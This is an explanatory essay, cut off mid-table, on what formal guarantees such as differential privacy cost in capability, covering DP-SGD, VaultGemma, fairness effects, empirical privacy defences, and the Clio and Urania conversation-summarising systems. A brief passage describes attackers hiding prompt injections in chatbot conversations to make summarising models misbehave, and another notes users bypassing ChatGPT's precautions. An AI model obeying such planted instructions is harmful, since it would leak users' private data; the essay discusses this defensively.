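# When formal guarantees cost capability, and whether safety should pay the price

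## What a formal guarantee promises and how its price is measured

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. Cryptographers and aircraft-control engineers have long used such proofs. Researchers now have them for some machine-learning systems too, such as a training procedure whose output reveals little about any one person's data, or an image classifier whose answer stays the same under any small change to the picture. Most AI developers instead train a system, attack it, fix the weaknesses they find, and release it once the attacks succeed rarely enough. A method that relies on such tests without a proof is called empirical.

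A formal guarantee usually makes a system less capable or harder to build. A private model makes more mistakes, and a provably correct program takes years to write. Whether safety justifies this sacrifice depends on exactly what the proof covers and which rival system is used for comparison, and people often get both wrong.

### What the proof covers

A guarantee consists of a specification that precisely states a property, a set of assumptions about the conditions under which the property holds, and a proof that the specification follows from the assumptions. If someone may try to break the system, the assumptions include a threat model, which lists what an attacker can do. When the assumptions don't hold, the guarantee gives no protection, and the system can fail even though the proof is correct.

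Data privacy supplies two examples. The usual proof for adding random noise to a published count assumes the noise has unlimited decimal places, but computers round numbers, and in naive implementations the rounding can reveal what the noise should hide. *Differential Privacy*, a series of posts from the US standards institute NIST, mentions this floating-point vulnerability. The second failure occurs when a thief copies the raw data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that NIST replaced with a final version in March 2025, warned that such a breach voids the guarantee completely.

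For a system that acts in the world, the assumptions have to include a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. The safety claim holds relative to that model, and world models are never quite right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to build AI systems around proofs, gives a simple rule for including the model's uncertainty in the conclusion. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most one in 10,000 at each step, a property proved for 1,000 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90%.

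### Where the probabilities come from

A deterministic proof involves no probabilities. If a programmer proves that a program never writes outside its own memory, no input, even a malicious one, can make it do so.

Some methods deliberately add random numbers to a calculation, and their guarantees are proofs about that randomness. The designer chose the distribution of the random numbers, so she knows it exactly and can derive the probability of each result. She doesn't need a theory of how the data arose, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything except the random numbers.

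A statistical bound from samples takes its probabilities from the world instead, which makes it much more fragile. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But even if failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles. The bound also holds only while the roads stay like the test roads, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

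Most AI safety testing does not yield even a bound of this kind. Testers devise their own attacks and cannot sample at random from future ones, so the number of faults they find puts no limit on the number they missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. An attack can establish a lower bound on the risk, while a proof establishes an upper bound. *That which we call private* (2019) applies both methods to the same trained models, whose true level of privacy lies between the two bounds.

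### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any output of a computation. It is a guarantee about a method's own randomness. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave the original definition. The version now in common use has one more term, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a system for summarising chatbot conversations, state it as follows. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for all datasets x and x′ that differ in one record and for every set of outputs E,

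Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 1, any output is at most 2.7 times as likely with a person's record in the data as without it. The factor rises to about 22,000 at ε = 10 and about 72 billion at ε = 25.

Delta (δ) is roughly the allowed probability that the limit fails, and it has to be tiny. For example, a procedure that picks one person at random out of 10,000 and publishes that person's full record exposes somebody every time it runs. It still meets the guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because changing any single record alters the probability of any outcome by at most 1/10,000.

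Survey researchers were using a method that meets the definition, called randomised response, four decades before the definition existed. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people have evaded tax. Each respondent draws a card that the pollster cannot see, gives the false answer if it is a spade, and otherwise answers truthfully. A tax evader therefore says yes with probability 3/4 and anybody else with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. The same ratio holds in reverse for no, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. If an outsider thought it 10% likely that a certain respondent had evaded tax, seeing that person answer yes can raise the estimate only to 25%.

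The pollster can still recover the total. If the true rate is 10%, then 30% of people say yes (three quarters of the evaders and one quarter of the rest). Doubling the observed share and subtracting 50 points gives back the 10%, but it also doubles the sampling error. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error is 0.92 percentage points, against 0.30 if everybody had answered directly and honestly. Since sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of respondents, the pollster would need about nine times as many, some 93,000, to match the precision of direct answers.

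Most of those extra respondents are needed because the pollster isn't trusted. Dwork and colleagues instead assume a trusted server, which holds the true answers and adds noise once, to the total. The noise follows the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve, with a scale of 1/ε for a simple count. One person can change the count by at most one, so the probability of any published figure changes by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people. Offsetting it takes 18 extra respondents, compared with 83,000 for the cards. The two designs have the same epsilon but different threat models, because the server now holds true answers that a thief can take. NIST pictures any such privacy claim as a pyramid, with epsilon as the small block on top and security and data collection underneath.

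Epsilons add up, so "budget" is an apt word. If a pollster asks the same question twice, with a fresh card each time, the total epsilon is 2 ln 3 and the ratio rises from 3 to 9. The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Liu and colleagues protect single conversations, so a user with fifty conversations has much weaker protection than the reported epsilon suggests. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, imagines a single model, trained on hospital records, with an epsilon of 21 for a patient, 7 for a visit and 2 for a diagnosis.

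If a study shows that smoking causes heart disease, anyone who knows that a man smokes learns something about his risk, whether or not he took part. Dwork and colleagues deliberately do not count this kind of disclosure as a privacy violation, and it is hard to see how they could without ruling out medical research.

### How much a given epsilon permits

The ratios are easier to judge when converted into an attacker's beliefs about whether a certain person's record is in the data. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* gives the formula, which multiplies the attacker's prior odds by e^ε. The table shows the highest resulting belief when δ is zero.

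| Belief beforehand | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | 99.999% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% | near certainty |
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% | near certainty |

These are upper limits, and *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) stresses that the odds often move by less. The gap can be very large. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers a weaker attacker, who knows a pool of people and must guess which half, chosen at random, went into the data. It proves that a procedure can limit this attacker to a factor of two even if it doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite epsilon.

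Nobody has settled which epsilon is small enough. NIST reports broad agreement that values below 5 are conservative, says that experience suggests values from 5 to 20 are robust in a variety of settings, and adds that higher values may still be meaningful. These ranges rest on experience with deployed systems, and the formula alone gives much less reassurance. Even at ε = 7, it allows a suspicion of 10% to grow to more than 99%. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (July 2026), Pathiraja and Reiter still found no standard approach to choosing epsilon. They suggest that data holders first decide what odds an adversary may reach and then work back to epsilon. A pollster who would let a suspicion rise from 10% to 25% is letting the odds triple, so epsilon is ln 3, as in the card survey.

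### The forms the price takes

The pollster lost accuracy, and could measure the loss as the number of extra respondents needed to make up for it. Guarantees for image classifiers also reduce accuracy, and the key measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly under every change of a given size. Other guarantees require more computation. Proving that a large neural network has a property takes more computing power than testing for it. Training under a privacy budget, as Google did with its language model VaultGemma, also takes more computing power than ordinary training to the same quality.

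Abstention means declining to answer or act when the guarantee could not otherwise hold. For example, the trusted server described by Dwork and colleagues may refuse any question whose answer depends too much on one person's data. Proving software correct mainly takes labour. Dalrymple and colleagues write that proving even fairly simple properties requires a great deal of effort from highly specialised people.

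A formal guarantee can also restrict design. A statistical agency might want to publish one protected dataset and let anyone ask any question of it. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under their definition, no such dataset can answer every harmless question, meaning one whose answer depends little on any one person, unless the number of records grows exponentially with the size of each record. Without that many records, the agency has to choose in advance which questions the dataset will answer.

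These costs have no common unit, and a table of results can easily hide some of them. A system that refuses a fifth of its questions may have a very low error rate on the rest, and three years spent writing proofs will not appear in any benchmark score.

### Compared with what?

The card survey needs nine times as many people as a direct survey in which everyone is honest. But people lie about tax, and if half of the evaders deny it when asked directly, the direct survey reports 5% when the true rate is 10%, however many people take part. The card survey is then worth the extra respondents, provided that the cards persuade people to follow the rules.

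A pollster could instead ask directly, delete the names, and hire an expert to try to identify respondents from the remaining data. This survey has the same standard error as the unprotected one and gives respondents some protection, but nobody can say how much.

How much capability a guarantee appears to sacrifice depends on the system it is compared with. Comparison with an unprotected system measures the combined loss from protection and proof, while comparison with an empirically protected system measures only the loss from proof. The benefit is also smaller in the second case, because testing has already removed part of the risk. For a developer releasing a product, the empirically protected system is usually the relevant comparison. Ted similarly observes that organisations that reject a differentially private release seldom withhold the data. They instead use something like k-anonymity,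 which hides each person in a group of at least k people with matching attributes. Researchers can also vary the baseline to find the source of a loss. Liu and colleagues compared their summaries with those of a pipeline with no formal guarantee, then ran their own system again without the noise to separate the loss caused by the noise from the loss caused by the redesign.

### Vacuous guarantees

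A guarantee is vacuous if it is true but too weak to exclude the harm in question, so whether it is vacuous depends on the harm as well as the number. Under differential privacy with ε = 10, an attacker who initially puts the probability that someone is in a dataset at one in a million can raise that estimate to at most 2.2%. The guarantee is of some use to a person who fears discovery in a national database, but of no use to a woman whose neighbour already half suspects that she took part in the local clinic's study. At ε = 25, it is vacuous for both of them.

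A large epsilon does not make a system unsafe. Sometimes epsilon is large only because the proof is loose. *That which we call private* reproduces results in which the same model, with the same noise and 71% accuracy, has an epsilon of 8,421 if one adds up the budget of every training step and an epsilon of 10 under a sharper method of accounting. A more accurate model in those results has an epsilon of 100 even under the sharper method. A guarantee that weak excludes practically nothing, yet the attack identified only 8.9% of the people in the model's training data, against 5% for a model so noisy that it had learnt almost nothing. NIST likewise knew of no successful attack on the deployed systems it listed, all of which had epsilons above 1.

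When the theorem excludes so little, the case for the system's privacy rests mainly on failed attacks, and the system belongs with the empirically tested ones. Ted would still prefer a large budget to an infinite one, for a good practical reason. If somebody finds an attack on a differentially private system, its operators can lower epsilon until the theorem rules the attack out. By contrast, raising k from 20 to 30 does not stop an attacker who isolates one person by comparing two published tables. But until the operators lower epsilon from 21, a patient in the imagined hospital data can rely only on the attackers' lack of success.

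## Training a language model with differential privacy: VaultGemma

Language models can memorise passages of their training text, and attackers can sometimes extract those passages word for word. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an epsilon of at most 2 for its entire training. Under that guarantee, somebody who thinks it 10% likely that a certain passage was in the training data can raise that estimate only to about 45%, even with full access to the model. Google trained VaultGemma on the same text as an earlier model, Gemma 2. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports the settings and test scores, so outsiders can work out much of what Google gave up for the guarantee.

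### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, the computer repeatedly takes a batch of examples, here sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each sequence it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to change that parameter to predict the sequence better. It averages the gradients and moves all the parameters a small step in that direction. An unusual sequence, such as one containing a stranger's phone number, may have a very large gradient and so affect the step greatly.

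Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits that effect:

1. Choose the batch at random, so that every sequence has the same small chance of entering it.
2. Measure the length of each sequence's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If it exceeds a fixed limit C, the clipping norm, shrink the gradient to length C.
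3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add an independent Gaussian random number to every entry of the sum. The standard deviation of this noise is σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size B and update the parameters.
5. Work out how much of the privacy budget the steps have used.

The private gradient in each step is therefore

g = (1/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC · z)

where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. One sequence can change the sum by at most C, and noise of a similar size hides the change.

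The fifth step depends heavily on the random choice of batches. VaultGemma's dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, and an average batch contained 517,989 of them. A given sequence therefore had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any one batch, and entered about four of the run's 100,000 batches. If an attacker knew which batch contained the sequence, the noise in that single training step would give an epsilon of about 11. The attacker's uncertainty about this brings epsilon for the whole run down to 2.

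### Why the batches are so large

Noise protects the sum, but the model learns from the average, so a larger batch dilutes the noise. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614. Divided by 517,989, this gives noise of about 1.2 millionths of the clipping norm in each entry of the average. There are a billion entries, however, and the length of the noise grows with the square root of their number, so in total it comes to about 4% of the clipping norm. With a batch of 1,000 and the same multiplier it would be about 19 times the clipping norm, although the averaged gradient can never be longer than the norm itself. (A smaller batch would permit a somewhat smaller multiplier at the same epsilon, since each sequence would enter fewer batches, but nothing like 500 times smaller.)

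Even 4% matters, because gradients from different sequences partly cancel, so their average can be much shorter than the clipping norm. Sinha and McKenna (2025), two members of the team, report in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* that the privacy noise is much greater than the natural randomness from sampling the data. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely averages out, while the useful signal accumulates.

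To run batches this large, Google used 2,048 chips, each handling four sequences at a time, and combined 64 rounds of results before each update. It also cut the sequences to 1,024 tokens to free computing power for larger batches, so the model learnt only from short stretches of text.

A bigger model makes the problem worse. Doubling the number of parameters leaves the maximum length of a clipped gradient unchanged but makes the noise 1.4 times as long. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show that, under the standard rule for adjusting step sizes, the useful part of each update shrinks towards zero as layers get wider. Developers often find good step sizes on a small model and reuse them on a large one, but this effect stops that from working. Wang and colleagues make it work again by giving the small model the same ratio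 of noise to signal in every layer as the large one, and they succeeded with several kinds of network, including GPT-2. Their method saves a lot of tuning but doesn't reduce the noise in the large model.

### Scaling laws for private training

Before training VaultGemma, Google's researchers wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation among model size, batch size and number of steps. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels and without noise. They assumed that privacy affects the final error almost entirely through the ratio of noise to batch size. This let them measure the effect of each ratio once and then calculate which combinations of epsilon, batch size and amount of data would produce that ratio.

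With the same amount of computation, the best model size is much smaller for private training than for ordinary training. For 10²² arithmetic operations, it is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Developers of ordinary models usually aim for about 20 training tokens per parameter, but for an epsilon between 1 and 10, a good ratio is between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter over about four passes through its data.

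More computation also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has only 114 million parameters. To get past this limit, a developer needs more people's data or a weaker guarantee, however much money they have. McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people and an epsilon of about 10 to train a billion-parameter model optimally.

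Even weakening the guarantee until it is meaningless removes only some of the drawbacks of training with differential privacy. At an epsilon of 1,000 the guarantee is vacuous, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaves more like it does at an epsilon of 1 than in ordinary training.

These laws come from fairly small models that predict missing words, whereas VaultGemma predicts the next word. The VaultGemma team therefore fitted the curves again with a refined method and forecast the model's final training error to within 1%.

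### What VaultGemma lost

The team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a recent Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 1.5B from 2019. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, ARC-Easy tests school science, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
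| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2, then six years old, beat VaultGemma by almost nine points on HellaSwag.

The comparison with Gemma 3 isn't matched for computation. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens, so VaultGemma processed about 27 times as many. Gemma 3 had the advantage of learning from the predictions of a teacher model, a technique known as distillation, and it used a newer mixture of data. Part of the gap may therefore not be due to privacy. Isolating the guarantee's effect on capability would require training VaultGemma again on the same data for the same number of steps,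 without the clipping and the noise.

Even that would understate the loss in capability relative to the best available alternative. VaultGemma's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters, which would surely have beaten all three models in the table.

Factual knowledge suffered most. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which learnt from the same mixture of text as VaultGemma but is twice as large. GPT-2 scored about the same as VaultGemma,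 at 39.1%, even though the articles were written after GPT-2's training ended and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. On articles about AI products, VaultGemma beat GPT-2 by 43.2% to 27.7%. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learnt none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. VaultGemma can answer some trivia questions at an epsilon of 2, so this threshold doesn't apply to a dataset with billions of sequences. Both results fit the way DP-SGD works, since the noise it adds during training makes a fact that appears in few sequences hard to learn.

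VaultGemma was the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy when Google released it. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (January 2026) credited VaultGemma's makers with the first billion-parameter language model of this kind, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

### What the guarantee covers

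Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in exactly one training sequence, and an attacker prompts the model with the owner's name. A model that had never seen the number might have a one in ten billion chance of producing it by luck. VaultGemma's guarantee limits the attacker's chance to e² (about 7.4) times that, plus delta, which is 1.1 in ten billion. The total is below one in a billion, a bound that no test could establish.

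The protection weakens quickly when text is repeated. The guarantee treats two copies of the same sequence as separate records, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues say that a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. For a number that appears in seven sequences, epsilon is 14 and the attacker's chance could be as high as 1 in 7,000. If the number is in the signature of a dozen mailing-list posts, the bound exceeds one and no longer limits the attacker's chance. A long document is also less well protected than a short one because it fills several sequences.

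To some extent this is deliberate. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. A language model has to learn widely repeated facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but the same mathematics applies to a rumour about a private person that fifty websites have copied. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that a guarantee for each user's entire contribution would be better when a developer knows who wrote each text, but web text rarely comes with that information.

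Delta is also slightly high for a dataset this size. It is about 1 in 9 billion, while the dataset has about 12.7 billion sequences, so a method that published one random sequence in full would satisfy the published epsilon and delta. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but readers can't tell that from epsilon and delta unless they also know the method.

The team also tested for memorisation. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They found no memorised text in VaultGemma, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount. This result is reassuring about repeated documents, for which the theorem's guarantee is weaker. It is weaker evidence about the most exposed sequences, because the team tested only a tiny share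 of the 12.7 billion sequences and sampled evenly across the sources instead of looking for the worst cases.

### Private fine-tuning of public models

Most developers who want a private model start with one already trained on public text and apply DP-SGD only while fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on their own sensitive data. This is easier than using DP-SGD from the start because the model already knows grammar and general facts, so it has much less to learn through the noise. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses from fine-tuning language models such as BERT and GPT-2 this way.

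Pretraining on public data can greatly improve the accuracy of private image classifiers. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, cite an accuracy of about 39% at an epsilon of 8 for the best private classifier trained only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A classifier pretrained on 4 billion images from the web and then privately fine-tuned reached 86.8% at an epsilon of 1, about the same as the best non-private classifier trained only on ImageNet.

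Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the resulting model private. The guarantee does not protect people whose data were in the pretraining set, and "public" text includes material that people posted by mistake or that others posted about them. If such a person finds her details in the output of a "privacy-preserving" model, the developer can only reply that her data weren't among the data considered worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues fear that such cases would make people distrust differential privacy where it does protect them, as in a census.

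They also object that researchers often test private fine-tuning on data that closely resemble the pretraining data. For example, every category in CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images, also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on pictures of cats. Medical records may be much less like anything on the web. They further object that the models that benefit most from pretraining tend to be too large for a phone, so users have to send their private messages to a company's server even when the model was trained with differential privacy.

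The second objection has some experimental support. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data. On articles about recent AI products, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter epsilon of 8. The privately fine-tuned model kept what it had learnt in pretraining but picked up little that was new. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) also proves that, for a very simple image classifier, pretraining helps less as the public and private data become less alike.

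The guarantee for the fine-tuning data still holds. A hospital can truthfully tell its patients that their records will have little effect on the model, as long as it doesn't describe the whole model as private. VaultGemma's guarantee covers all of its training data, but its poor scores show why few developers train a model this way.

### Who bears the loss of accuracy

The loss in accuracy can be much larger for some people than the average suggests. In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for some groups than others, for instance more for women than men, in tasks such as guessing age from a photograph. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies that followed. A model predicts members of a rare group badly at first, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them more. Later researchers found that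 the effect can appear even with small imbalances and large epsilons, and can harm a majority group if its data are more complex.

Xu and Chen derive a similar result mathematically. In their upper limit on a group's error, the part due to privacy noise is inversely proportional to the strength of the group's distinguishing features and to its share of the data, so halving that share roughly doubles this part. This happens because fewer examples supply less signal while the noise stays the same. Their proof covers only two-layer networks, but this reason is simple enough to apply more widely.

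One group of researchers suggested that the inequality arises mainly because developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets, with tasks such as predicting income, bar exam results and rearrest, mostly at an epsilon of 5. Choosing settings specifically for private training often gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness, but didn't reliably remove the inequality. The results also varied with the dataset and the measure. On the income data, DP-SGD widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in another common measure of performance. Tuning on private data also leaks some information, which the developer should count against the privacy budget.

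*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) finds that privacy protection can also be unequal, with some groups remaining easier to attack than others after DP-SGD. It proposes a modified method that narrows the difference but slightly reduces accuracy. The method does not change any inequality in the model's predictions.

Most of these experiments used small models trained on tables and images, so they don't show how much worse VaultGemma serves groups such as speakers of a rare dialect. Better methods can reduce unnecessary noise, but some loss will probably remain, because a model can't learn much from a handful of records while revealing almost nothing about them. If only three training sequences use a certain dialect word, a guarantee that limits the effect of every sequence also limits what the model can learn about that word.

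### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

Because a small epsilon reduces accuracy so much, researchers have proposed many defences that seem to resist attacks but have no proof of privacy. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested five of them on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They also ran DP-SGD as another empirical defence, with so little noise that its guarantee was vacuous.

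Earlier tests measured how many training images an attacker could identify on average, which can hide severe privacy loss for a few people. Aerni and colleagues first trained 20,000 unprotected models and found that the attack identified about 4% of training images overall but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. They therefore replaced 500 training images with especially vulnerable ones, such as pictures with wrong labels, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. For each defence, they trained 64 models, each including a random half of these images, and adapted both the attack and the choice of images to that defence. The table shows how often the attacker correctly identified a training image while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 of the images not used in training.

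| Method | Accuracy | Ordinary images, standard attack | Vulnerable images, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP (hides the model's confidence) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| MoCo (learns mostly without labels) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| RelaxLoss (stops the model fitting too closely) | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DFKD (trains a second model on synthetic images) | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA (combines models that haven't seen the image) | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
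| DP-SGD, epsilon above 3,000 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon above 100 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

DFKD looked like the safest of the five under the standard attack but was the second worst under the adapted one. SELENA came with a proof that it leaks nothing about an image if an attacker asks only about that image. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover attacks that use near-duplicates. If the training set contains a near-duplicate of a mislabelled image, the near-duplicate can reveal that image.

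DP-SGD did much better than any defence of similar accuracy, even though its formal guarantee was vacuous. The guarantee is calculated for the worst possible dataset and an attacker who can see every update, while the attacker in these tests saw only the finished model. Clipping also limits the influence of every image, including those the designers never thought to test, whereas the other defences depend on intuitions about what makes a model leak. DP-SGD is therefore useful apart from its formal guarantee.

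The advantage has limits. When Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to reach 91.9% accuracy, the attack recognised 63.2% of the vulnerable images, a higher share than for SELENA, which was also more accurate. SELENA's figure understates the risk, however, because the twin was present only half the time, and when it was always present the attack succeeded almost every time. The experiments cover one dataset of small images, and a better attack might raise the 9.5%.

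Still, the figures distinguish fairly well between the accuracy lost to protection and the accuracy lost to a formal guarantee. Compared with no defence, the DP-SGD model with 91.1% accuracy was 3.4 points less accurate but cut the attacker's success from 100% to 9.5%. Developers would have to give up considerably more accuracy for a guarantee with an epsilon of 8 or less. Aerni and colleagues know of no technique that combines such a guarantee with high accuracy on these images without using public data.

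## Summarising private conversations with and without a guarantee: Clio and Urania

Companies that run chatbots want to know what people use them for, partly to improve the product and partly to catch misuse. But people discuss their illnesses, debts and divorces with chatbots, and staff couldn't read millions of messages a day. Anthropic and Google have each built a system in which language models read the conversations and write short descriptions of the common topics. Anthropic's system, Clio, protects users with several layers of filtering but has no formal proof of privacy. Google's system, Urania, uses differential privacy, which provides a formal guarantee. The two designs are otherwise so similar that comparing them shows unusually clearly how much the guarantee reduces capability.

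### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main stages:

1. **Extraction.** A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in a sentence or two. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups answers with similar numbers. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
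3. **Summary.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit anything private.
4. **Audit.** A model rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio deletes those with a 1 or a 2.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49. The resulting groups can be very specific. One was people asking the model to run a fantasy role-playing game, and another was people working on traffic flow.

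Anthropic also uses Clio to find abuse, such as a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. For these investigations it switches off the minimum group sizes and the audit, and a few authorised employees can trace a group back to individual accounts. Differential privacy cannot allow this tracing, because it limits what anyone can learn from a single record. The two methods are therefore alternatives only for learning about users in general.

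Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy but judged it difficult to apply to a system that produces rich text. Adding noise to a count is easy, but nobody knows a good way to add it to a sentence. They relied instead on several layers of protection, each of which might catch what the others missed, and measured how well the whole system worked.

In an accuracy test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. The conversations covered 20 known subjects in 15 languages. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the extracted answers and none of the final descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of examples correctly in a separate test of 1,237, about half of which contained invented private details.

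These are good results for ordinary conversations, but the privacy test included nobody trying to make Clio leak. The auditor that measured the leaks was also the last layer of protection, so any kind of leak it could not detect would get through and not be counted.

### How Urania works

Liu and colleagues found a way around the problem of noisy sentences. Urania adds noise only to numbers, and a language model then writes the sentences from the noisy results. The extraction stage is much the same as Clio's, and the rest works as follows:

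1. **Private clustering.** A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, so that no single conversation can move a centre much. Each conversation then joins the group with the nearest centre.
2. **Noisy sizes.** Urania counts the conversations in each group, adds noise to the count, and skips the group if the result is too small.
3. **Noisy keywords.** For a sample of conversations in each group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the votes for each keyword, adds noise, and keeps the keywords with the highest totals.
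4. **Summary.** A model writes the title and description from those keywords alone. It never sees the conversations.

The total epsilon is the sum of what the first three steps use, plus a little more if the keyword list comes from private conversations. Each conversation belongs to only one group, so counting keywords in a thousand groups uses no more epsilon than counting them in one. The fourth step uses none, because further processing of keywords that are already protected can't reveal more about a person.

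The guarantee also protects against an attack that Clio's tests left out. An attacker can put prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to make a model misbehave, in their own conversations with the chatbot. Clio's layers depend on models ignoring these and following their original instructions. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record whatever the other records contain, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote every conversation but one. The victim's conversation still contributes only five votes and shifts the centre of a group only slightly.

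### What the guarantee cost

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of real chats. Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so the researchers wrote a simplified version of Clio for comparison. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics in this unprotected version's summaries that also appeared in Urania's. They also showed a language model one conversation at a time, with the summary each system had assigned to it, and asked which summary was better. Each epsilon in the table is the total across all the steps.

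| Total epsilon | Topic coverage | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 | not tested |
| 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

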